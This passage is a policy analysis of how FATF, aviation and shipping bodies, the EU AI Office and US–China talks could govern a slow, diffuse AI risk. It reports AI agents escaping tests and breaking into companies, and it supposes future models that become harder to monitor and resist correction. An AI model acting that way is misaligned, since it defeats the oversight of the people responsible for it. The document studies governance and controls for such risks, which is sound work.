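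Those standards are forty recommendations to governments, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. FATF's members can revise the recommendations at plenary meetings three times a year. They adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. They later extended the rules to cryptocurrencies, and more than 120 countries have adopted that part, according to Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*. Wagman once chaired FATF's risk group.

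FATF checks countries through mutual evaluations. Experts from other countries read a state's laws, interview its regulators, police and bankers, and write a report for the plenary to approve. They grade the state separately on whether it has the right laws and on eleven practical outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. FATF (2025) said its current round of evaluations puts more weight on results.

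FATF can place a country with serious weaknesses on one of two lists. Its *grey list* (2026) covers countries that have promised to fix their weaknesses by agreed dates and accept closer monitoring. The black list is for the worst cases, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*. FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to check dealings with Myanmar more carefully. Countries leave the grey list once a visiting team confirms that they have carried out their plans, as Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco did in October 2026.

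FATF can't fine anyone. As National Law Review explains, an American bank's duties come from American law, and a grey listing doesn't by itself require stricter checks on every customer from the grey-listed country. Most of the pressure comes from banks' fear of their own regulators. A bank that mishandles a risky client can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to make payments in dollars, so many banks, Trager says, stop doing business in blacklisted countries.

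The plenary decides by consensus, although a member that objects alone usually gives way. In February 2018 China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey reportedly opposed grey-listing Pakistan. The proposal passed once China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections.

### What listing achieves

Listing seems to change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that 76 per cent of countries complied with the forty recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

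The evidence on capital flows is more mixed. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. That is a huge effect, and it is hard to separate from the effects of other problems in countries with weak regulators. A 2017 study by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found that blacklisting had no general effect on cross-border bank flows. Whichever finding is right, a finance minister who expects to lose investment has reason to change the law.

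The most serious criticism of FATF is that countries pass the laws and little else changes. FATF's 2022 review gave 97 per cent of the countries it had assessed low or moderate marks for how well their banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, estimated in 2020 that the whole system takes less than 0.1 per cent of criminals' money from them. His figure depends on rough guesses about how much money criminals have, but nobody has shown that the true share is large. This criticism applies especially to AI. A parliament could require a person to approve every automated loan decision, and a bank could comply by hiring someone to approve them all without reviewing them.

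FATF has also been hard on poor countries. To avoid trouble, banks have closed the accounts of charities and of firms that migrants use to send money home, and some governments have used FATF's rules as a pretext for harassing campaign groups. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that assessors had found low effectiveness in 84 per cent of the outcomes they examined in the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Those countries have few investigators and accountants to spare. The plenary responded by agreeing to tailor its assessments for countries with little capacity, so that they can start with the most important reforms, The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* reported. An AI body would need the same arrangement from the start,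 because a ministry may have turned to AI to make up for a shortage of officials.

### Aviation and shipping

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, was created by a treaty that 52 governments negotiated in about a month and signed in December 1944. Its Council of 36 states can adopt a safety standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of all members register disapproval, which is very hard to organise. No single state has a veto, but any state can opt out by notifying ICAO that its own rules differ. Other countries can then see the difference and decide how to treat that state's aircraft.

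The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses a method called tacit acceptance. Its members used to have to explicitly approve each change to the main safety treaty, and some changes never got enough approvals to take effect. Since the 1974 version of that treaty, a change normally counts as accepted after a set period unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A government that objects in time isn't bound by the change, but its ships still have to enter foreign ports, where inspectors can detain them. Port officials apply the same rules to ships from countries that never joined the treaty.

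ICAO and the IMO both audit governments. ICAO's auditors check whether a state has proper aviation laws, licenses pilots competently and fixes the problems it finds. If they think a state can't oversee its airlines, they can declare a "significant safety concern". They did this to Thailand in 2015, and Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines before ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. Trager and colleagues describe how Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States sent experts to help Kyrgyzstan fix its problems after a 2016 audit. The IMO's audits have been compulsory since 2016, but it mostly circulates the lessons without naming the countries.

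Other states, not the two organisations, punish a state that fails an audit. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign governments meet ICAO standards and can bar their airlines from flying to the United States. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if they were issued under rules at least as strict as ICAO's. In 2015 Britain stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

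Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. ICAO deserves some of the credit, but so do jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts. It isn't possible to tell from these figures how much each contributed.

A government can score well in an audit even when its regulator relies heavily on the company it regulates, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The United States had scored far above the world average in ICAO's audit, but its regulator had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. AI regulators would probably depend even more on developers' own staff, because few other people understand the models, and a good audit score could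 hide that dependence.

These organisations also learn most of what they know from crashes. Investigators recover the flight recorders, work out what went wrong and recommend a change to the rules. Governments agreed the first treaty on safety at sea in 1914 because the *Titanic* had sunk two years earlier. In the test case, there is no crash to investigate for ten years, so a similar body would lack its main source of knowledge.

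### The 2023 proposal

Trager and colleagues combined features of all three organisations in a plan for an International AI Organization. It would certify countries that had adopted its standards and could enforce them. It would cover only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expected military agreements to take longer.

Under the proposal's example standard, a government would license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would ban new models at the same training threshold. Data centre operators would have to report customers who were training frontier models or using them for high-risk purposes. Reporting high-risk uses is the most useful part for diffuse risk, because a government could define lending or public contracts as high-risk.

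National regulators would deal with the developers. This has a practical advantage over international inspection, because developers' training methods are valuable secrets that the United States would be reluctant to show inspectors from rival countries. Small countries that couldn't afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, but would still have to impose any penalties themselves.

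Certified countries would ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. The plan cleverly requires countries to write these restrictions into their own law before they can be certified. Sanctions usually fail because each government hopes another will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this rule the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. Trager and colleagues admit that the departure of one or two big markets could set off a chain of exits.

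They also argue that the restrictions would be legal. World trade law allows exceptions for safety and national security, and it favours rules based on international standards over ones a country invents for itself. That may well be right, but the World Trade Organization has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, so a legal victory would give a small country little protection against American retaliation.

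### The December 2026 proposal

Trager returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, after a year when AI agents broke into several companies. He now wants an organisation for AI stability that governments could found within months, through a declaration by leaders or ministers. One obvious occasion would be the G20 summit that Britain will host in Manchester in November 2027, where it wants a pact on common AI standards, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

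Trager suggests several standards. Members could ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and they could require developers to accept outside monitoring and safety evaluations. They could also allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and in a way that people can stop. Because laws are public, other countries could check whether the United States requires companies to report incidents without visiting those companies. FATF's experience suggests that it is harder to check how well a law works in practice.

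The organisation would learn what companies do from the firms that rent out computing power and from agreements under which leading developers share information directly. Computing firms would look for signs of violations in their own systems and report them, much as banks report suspicious payments, according to *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the article. A firm that reports on its customers might expect to lose them, but if every member had the same rule, those customers would have no better alternative. Governments could later add a global register of computing power.

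The trade measures would be much the same as in the 2023 plan. For example, the Netherlands could withhold its chip-making machines from a country that failed certification, Germany its optical equipment, South Korea its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan their materials. Countries that complied would get easier access to advanced models, computing power and trade deals.

According to the Bulgarian summary, Trager also accepts that the organisation couldn't verify compliance as thoroughly as nuclear inspectors do, or stop a secret government programme without tracking chips and inspecting sites. He sees it as groundwork for stricter measures. The difficulty of stopping secret programmes matters less for diffuse risk, because the uses of AI that contribute to it, such as approving bank loans, aren't secret.

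### Whether Washington and Beijing would join

The organisation would be much stronger if the United States and China joined, since they hold most of the world's computing power for AI. Trager thinks they might. According to the Bulgarian summary, he notes that Xi Jinping has called for AI to stay under human control and that Donald Trump said in November that he and Xi had agreed to introduce joint safeguards. Membership would also make it easier for both countries to sell their technology abroad, and the countries that supply their chips and buy their models could press them to join.

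Trump has not always sounded so willing. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Lagardien, 2026, *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*). He made the two statements about two months apart, so it would be unwise to design an institution around either.

Trager would offer the United States and China permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, while holding them to the same rules as everyone else. They probably wouldn't join without those seats. But if listing a country also required consensus, each would have to agree to its own listing.

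FATF's treatment of powerful members is not encouraging. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest mark for preventing people from hiding behind anonymous companies, but the plenary never grey-listed it. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to disclose their owners, and FATF raised the mark in 2024. A year later the US Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from the requirement. The plenary adopted a new report on the United States in October 2026, which is due out in December, according to The Tribune. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but it has not listed Russia, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. FATF has grey-listed other members, including Turkey and South Africa, so membership alone doesn't protect a country.

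One remedy is to exclude the country under assessment from the decision. The forerunner of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted such a rule in 1992 and used it that year to suspend Yugoslavia. In an AI organisation, the United States and China might each be happy to see the other listed. But each would also know that it would be assessed too, and they could easily agree not to list each other.

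Trager thinks the organisation would be worth having even if the two countries stay out. Their developers would have to follow its rules or risk losing customers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. Access to the European market alone is a strong incentive to comply. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr make a similar case for joint conditions on market access, and PYMNTS reports that they also want Brazil and South Africa to take part.

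Relying on this has two problems. FATF became powerful partly because the United States backed it and banks everywhere need dollars, whereas an AI organisation might have to use trade pressure against the United States. The pressure would also weaken as the risk grew. In the first year, a country could threaten to stop buying models from an uncertified home state and expect only some inconvenience. By the eighth year, its banks and ministries would barely function without those models, and the home state would know it. Members would therefore have to agree on the conditions early, while they could still bear the consequences of carrying out the threat.

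### Two standards for a slow risk

Wagman argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons, because private firms compete across borders in both finance and AI and no single firm can contain the danger. Wagman also recommends judging countries by results, since detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide which results to measure. FATF could draw on decades of police work against money laundering, whereas the cumulative effects of AI are still poorly understood.

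Two standards might still catch part of the slow risk in the test case. The first borrows from aviation, though neither Trager nor Wagman proposes it.

The first standard would require every large bank and ministry that uses AI for loans, hiring or contracts to show that its staff can still catch the model's mistakes. The rate at which staff overrule the model isn't enough evidence, because it falls both when the model improves and when staff catch fewer of its errors, which is the handover itself. Suppose the model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and loan officers catch 80 per cent of its errors, so they overrule it in 8 per cent of cases. If the model improves until it is wrong only 1 per cent of the time and the officers stay just as alert, the rate falls to 0.8 per cent. It also falls to 0.8 per cent if the model never improves and the officers catch only 8 per cent of its errors.

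A regulator could tell them apart by planting errors. Airport X-ray machines already show security staff fake images of weapons to check that they are paying attention. A bank's supervisor could slip 100 deliberately bad recommendations into the officers' normal work each year and count how many they stopped. Staff should also have to decide some cases with the model switched off. ICAO's standards already require airline pilots to pass a check of their flying and emergency skills twice a year, partly because skills fade when the autopilot does most of the flying.

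The second standard would apply to research inside the developers. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs and on what must slow down or pause when they appear. The signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, and working methods that make it harder for people to see what the systems are doing. Combined with Trager's rule on supervised self-improvement, this could become a duty on home states to make developers report how many of their experiments a model had chosen without a person's approval. Above an agreed share, a developer could not hand more research over to the model until outside assessors had confirmed that its researchers still understood the work and could stop it.

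The first standard is easier to defend than the second, because a planted error is either caught or missed. Developers could argue for years about what counts as choosing an experiment, and a researcher who approves 500 proposals in a morning has done little supervising. The agreed share would also be close to a guess. FATF and ICAO revise their rules as they learn, so the other states could correct a poor first guess if the home states let them.

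### The test case before the standard-setting body

Suppose leaders set up the organisation in the first year, and all sixty governments and both home states join. By the third year it has adopted both standards. The home states accept the limit on automated research fairly easily because their developers are still well below it.

In the fourth year the bank's profits are up and nobody has complained, but its supervisor still has to plant errors. The loan officers catch 35 out of 100, down from 80 two years earlier, and the government must report this figure even if nobody is worried. Full evaluations would be much less frequent. FATF has taken about ten years to return to the United States, so on a similar timetable some of the sixty countries would not be evaluated for the first time until after the handover was nearly complete. The standard-setting body would therefore have to rely mainly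 on the yearly figures.

It is less clear what should happen to a country that fails. The trade measures in both of Trager's proposals would cut off its supply of AI. A country that fails the first standard can't manage without AI, so an export ban would bring on the collapse that the standard was supposed to prevent. FATF's milder method, the grey list, fits better. If the organisation put the country on such a list, foreign lenders might ask its banks harder questions and charge them more, since a bank whose staff can't spot a bad loan is a riskier borrower. That would give the banks a reason to keep training people.

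Some banks would cheat by keeping one attentive team for the tests and letting everyone else approve whatever the model suggested. Some governments would pass the law but never plant an error.

In the sixth year the developers' models start choosing their own experiments, and the limit on automated research begins to matter. The requirement for consensus now helps, because neither home state can loosen the limit unless the other members agree. A home state could still ignore the limit, and the organisation probably couldn't list that state. The other members could threaten to stop buying models from that state's developers, and the threat would be most believable from governments whose officials had kept passing their tests.

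If the models began to resist correction in the eleventh year, the organisation could not order anyone to switch them off, though countries that had kept passing the tests could more easily do without them.

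## The European Commission's AI Office

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, can fine an AI developer, take a model off the market in 27 countries, or order the developer to open its models to inspectors. No other body that answers to many states can act so directly against a developer. These powers come from the EU's 2024 AI Act, and the Commission's AI Office in Brussels carries out most of the work under it. However, the Office's strongest powers apply to one model at a time, while the danger in the test case comes from thousands of organisations using many models.

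### What the largest developers must do

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the law presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can argue that its model is harmless. DeepSeek-V3 falls below this threshold, which is ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

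The Commission can change the threshold, and will probably need to as developers get more capability from the same computation. It can also add a smaller model to the group. When it does, it must consider, among other factors, whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use the model. This criterion is promising for diffuse risk because it measures how widely people use a model, not just how capable it is.

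The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a serious incident as a death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A lending model that discriminated against women might qualify, but loan officers gradually ceasing to check a model would not.

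### Inspections, orders and fines

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers are inadequate, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to ask for all the access the developer's employees have, including the source code and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). They can also make the developer turn off any logs that would reveal what they were testing.

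If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour to end an investigation.

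The Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This power comes from procedural rules that the Commission itself adopted in July 2026. It is therefore in place before an emergency, as it must be to address a risk that builds slowly and ends fast.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so a fine based on that year could reach about $390 million, or eleven days' revenue. OpenAI could afford that, since it agreed a funding round of up to $40 billion the same year. A fine imposed in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue and could be considerably larger, but losing the European market would probably still hurt OpenAI more.

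### The first cases

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. It required more than thirty companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data to provide them and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

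OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the break-ins by their agents that summer. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reported that the replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said that the Commission planned to open proceedings in December or January. On 6 December the Commission was still studying the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently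 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Whether the AI Act covers these cases is legally disputed, and the answer matters a good deal for diffuse risk. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the tests from which the agents escaped. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Office won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the developers failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

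In the test case, the developers' models take over AI research without escaping, so the official's argument would not help, but the second argument might. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), written before enforcement began, also suggests that developers can't use an exception for purely internal processes if a model poses systemic risk. But that passage concerns models that developers build into their own products. A model that never leaves a laboratory in California may well fall outside the Act, and EU judges have yet to rule on the question.

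The Office does well on the test of agenda constraints. It can open a case without a request from any government, and its full-time staff can return to the same subject every year. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts that can send the Office formal warnings. Uuk reports that in November the Office briefed an advisory forum on the automation of AI research, so it is already following one part of the test case. However, its most prominent cases began with break-ins, and investigating those could easily occupy most of its experts.

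### Whether a slow risk counts as systemic

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to "the society as a whole", whether or not anyone intended it. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely through the products built on them.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. It requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Its description of loss of control includes models that create or improve other models on their own, which covers much of what happens to AI research in the test case. Developers must also consider a longer list of possible risks, including threats to democratic processes and the concentration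 of power.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one relevant here, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

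The handover of decisions in the test case fits parts of this definition well. It affects society as a whole, and the Code treats harm that compounds or is hard to reverse as more likely to be systemic. But the Code also gives weight to speed, and the handover is slow. A more serious problem is that a bank might be using a three-year-old model that is no longer among the most advanced. The model's developer could argue that the bank's dependence on it has nothing to do with advanced capabilities.

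The definition also limits each developer's assessment to its own model. Suppose five developers each supply a fifth of Europe's banks. Each could reasonably find that withdrawing its model would only send those banks to the other four, and conclude that its model adds almost nothing to the risk. All five assessments could be correct while the banks' total dependence on AI kept growing, and no developer has a duty to assess the models' combined effect.

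The Commission can question all five developers, so it could ask each one how many European banks and ministries use its model, and for what, then add up the answers. It could then seek the same commitment from every developer, for example that a lending tool won't show its recommendation until the loan officer has recorded a decision. A developer that did this alone would lose customers, but the risk would be smaller if its rivals had to do the same. The legal basis would be open to challenge, because the Commission would have to show that each model contributed to a systemic risk.

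### Rules for banks and the 2026 amendments

Another part of the AI Act is closer to the test case. It treats hiring and lending to individuals as high-risk uses of AI, though it does not list the award of public contracts. A bank that uses a high-risk system must assign trained people to oversee it and give them the authority to overrule it. The system's design must also help them notice when they are relying on it too much, a requirement evidently written with cases like the inattentive loan officer in mind.

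These rules have not started yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The amendments also changed a duty on staff training that was already in force. Since February 2025, organisations using AI had to do their best to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justifies the new wording by the burden on companies. The change is small, but it loosens a rule that could have kept people competent to check the models.

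The amendments kept the duties for systemic-risk models and gave the Office more authority over AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other systems. For a bank's lending tool, that authority will usually be the financial supervisor that already oversees the bank. The EU therefore already divides the work much as the test case requires, with a central office for the developers and national supervisors for the banks.

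From December 2027, banks that use AI to judge borrowers must assess its effect on people's rights and send the results to the national authority. Uuk reports that the Commission is accepting comments on the form for these assessments until 15 January 2027. The Commission could use the form to ask banks how many of a model's mistakes their staff catch. That would give supervisors a yearly figure if banks had to keep it up to date.

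### Who can block a decision

No government can veto a Commission decision against a developer. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and every mention of it in the Act legally means the Commission. The 27 commissioners, one from each member state, decide by majority if they disagree, and they may not take instructions from their governments. The Commission must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, but it doesn't need the board's approval. The United States and China have no vote, so the Office passes the veto test better than any body discussed so far.

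Developers can go to court instead. The EU's judges can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. This can take more than a decade. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power, and an EU court annulled the fine in 2022. A court challenge doesn't automatically suspend an order, so a developer ordered to withdraw its model would have to do so in the meantime unless a judge agreed to a delay.

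A shortage of staff may be a bigger constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU was then adding 38 people to the Office (AP, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). In an open letter that Uuk describes, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that the Act's strictest duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Member states and the European Parliament set the EU's budget, so they could weaken the Office by cutting its funding, without voting on a case.

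Washington also pressures the Commission. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google in July 2026 under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. In December 2025 the United States had barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the EU's digital laws, from entering the country. The Google fine suggests that such threats don't always work, but they could still make the Commission hesitate to withdraw a leading American model, especially over a harm that voters haven't noticed yet.

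### Military and national security uses

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them, so a model that a developer sells to both banks and armies remains subject to the Act in its civilian uses. The Act also partly covers police use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have needed people to enforce their orders. The Office could see some of what happens as police forces automate this work, but very little of what happens in armies and intelligence services.

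### Whether the rules spread beyond Europe

The EU's rules would matter more for diffuse risk if they changed what developers do outside the EU. CeSIA's *International Governance* describes the "Brussels effect", a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two, and other governments may copy the rules into their own law.

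Apple's recent history suggests that EU rules sometimes spread worldwide and sometimes don't. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple switched the iPhone to that port worldwide in 2023. But when another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, it initially allowed them only in the EU. Making two kinds of phone is expensive, while changing software for one region is fairly cheap. A rule probably spreads more easily if companies only have to comply once, before the product goes on sale.

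Once a developer has tested a new model to meet EU rules, the results are just as valid in other countries. But if the EU requires loan officers to record their own decision before consulting the model, the developer can switch that feature off for customers outside Europe. The duties most likely to spread beyond the EU are therefore the ones that do least to address the bank-lending test case. Other governments could still copy the rules for banks, which don't need the developer's cooperation.

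Developers can also withhold products from the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its next models that handle both images and text, because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. OpenAI left most of Europe out when it launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, and added it a few months later. Long delays would slightly reduce Europe's dependence on AI, but they would turn voters and businesses against the Act. Developers have good reason to return, since the EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and conditions set jointly by several large markets would be even harder to avoid.

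### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, has produced a treaty with a wider purpose. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council members, and had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

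Governments that join the convention agree to protect democratic institutions and individual autonomy throughout the life of an AI system. The convention applies directly to public authorities, so it would cover the ministries in the test case, including how they award contracts. For private companies, each government can either apply the convention's obligations or take other appropriate measures to the same end. The convention exempts national defence and most research, and lets governments exempt national security activities. Members must report on what they have done, but there are no fines or other sanctions. The convention's mandate fits diffuse risk better than the AI Act's rules for models, but its enforcement is far weaker.

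### The test case before the AI Office

Suppose twenty of the sixty countries are in the EU and neither home state is. By the fourth year, the rules for high-risk uses are in force. As the law requires, the bank has put trained loan officers in charge of its model, and they approve nearly everything it recommends. The bank's supervisor could find that this isn't real oversight and order the bank to improve. But the AI Act sets no minimum for how many errors the officers must catch, so a busy supervisor could just as easily accept the bank's paperwork.

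The Office could ask the five developers how widely European banks and ministries use their models. If the answers were worrying, it could seek commitments on how lending tools present their recommendations. It could do much less for the procurement officials, because the award of public contracts isn't on the high-risk list. EU lawmakers could add it to the list without unanimous agreement, though governments might be reluctant to regulate their own ministries more strictly.

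In the sixth year, when the developers' models start choosing their own experiments, the Office would have a clearer case. The Code already lists models that improve other models as a source of loss of control. Evaluators with the same access as employees could check how much the human researchers still understood, and the Commission could make continued sales in Europe depend on what they found. The developers would reply that the Act exempts research on unreleased models, and the judges might take until the ninth or tenth year to rule.

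By the eleventh year the Commission could block the models within days, but only in the EU. The developers could keep running them elsewhere, and European banks that had come to depend on them would suffer first. The threat of withdrawal, like a threat to stop buying models, would have been far more credible in the fourth year. In an emergency the Office could give its evaluators' findings to the home states, but those states would have to shut the models down themselves.

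## The US–China channel and coalitions of willing states

Governments can act on AI without waiting for a body in which every country has a say. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, can make agreements with each other, and other countries can form coalitions that leave out whoever objects. Both kinds of arrangement existed by late 2026. Small groups reach agreement faster, but the US–China talks exclude most of the countries whose banks and ministries use AI models, and the other coalitions have no direct authority over most of the leading developers.

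### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November the two countries agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. But they held no second round of talks for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and they settled the details during Xi's visit to Washington in September.

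China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, which covers AI briefly as the seventh of eight items. The two countries establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), makes the same commitments but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference in wording is harmless in a press release, but officials will eventually need to agree on one definition of an incident.

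Trump set limits on the talks. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", Mint reported. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to a country it led by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These remarks seem to rule out a joint slowdown, and perhaps any exchange that would show how far ahead American developers are.

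The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a fuller agenda that could include responses to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, in a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". The test case involves the loss of human judgement, so the dialogue could in principle cover diffuse risk, but China's public summary didn't mention it as a topic.

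### What happened in November

The dialogue may not have met as promised. Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session on AI. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

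Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement. The Chinese account was broader and vaguer, with Xi wanting the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

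Even an unwritten understanding about armies has some value, because the UN's scientific panel and the EU's AI Office can't examine purely military AI. But involving a human may not achieve much, since a commander could approve every target the model suggests, just as a loan officer could approve every loan. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

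### Why an incident channel would stay silent

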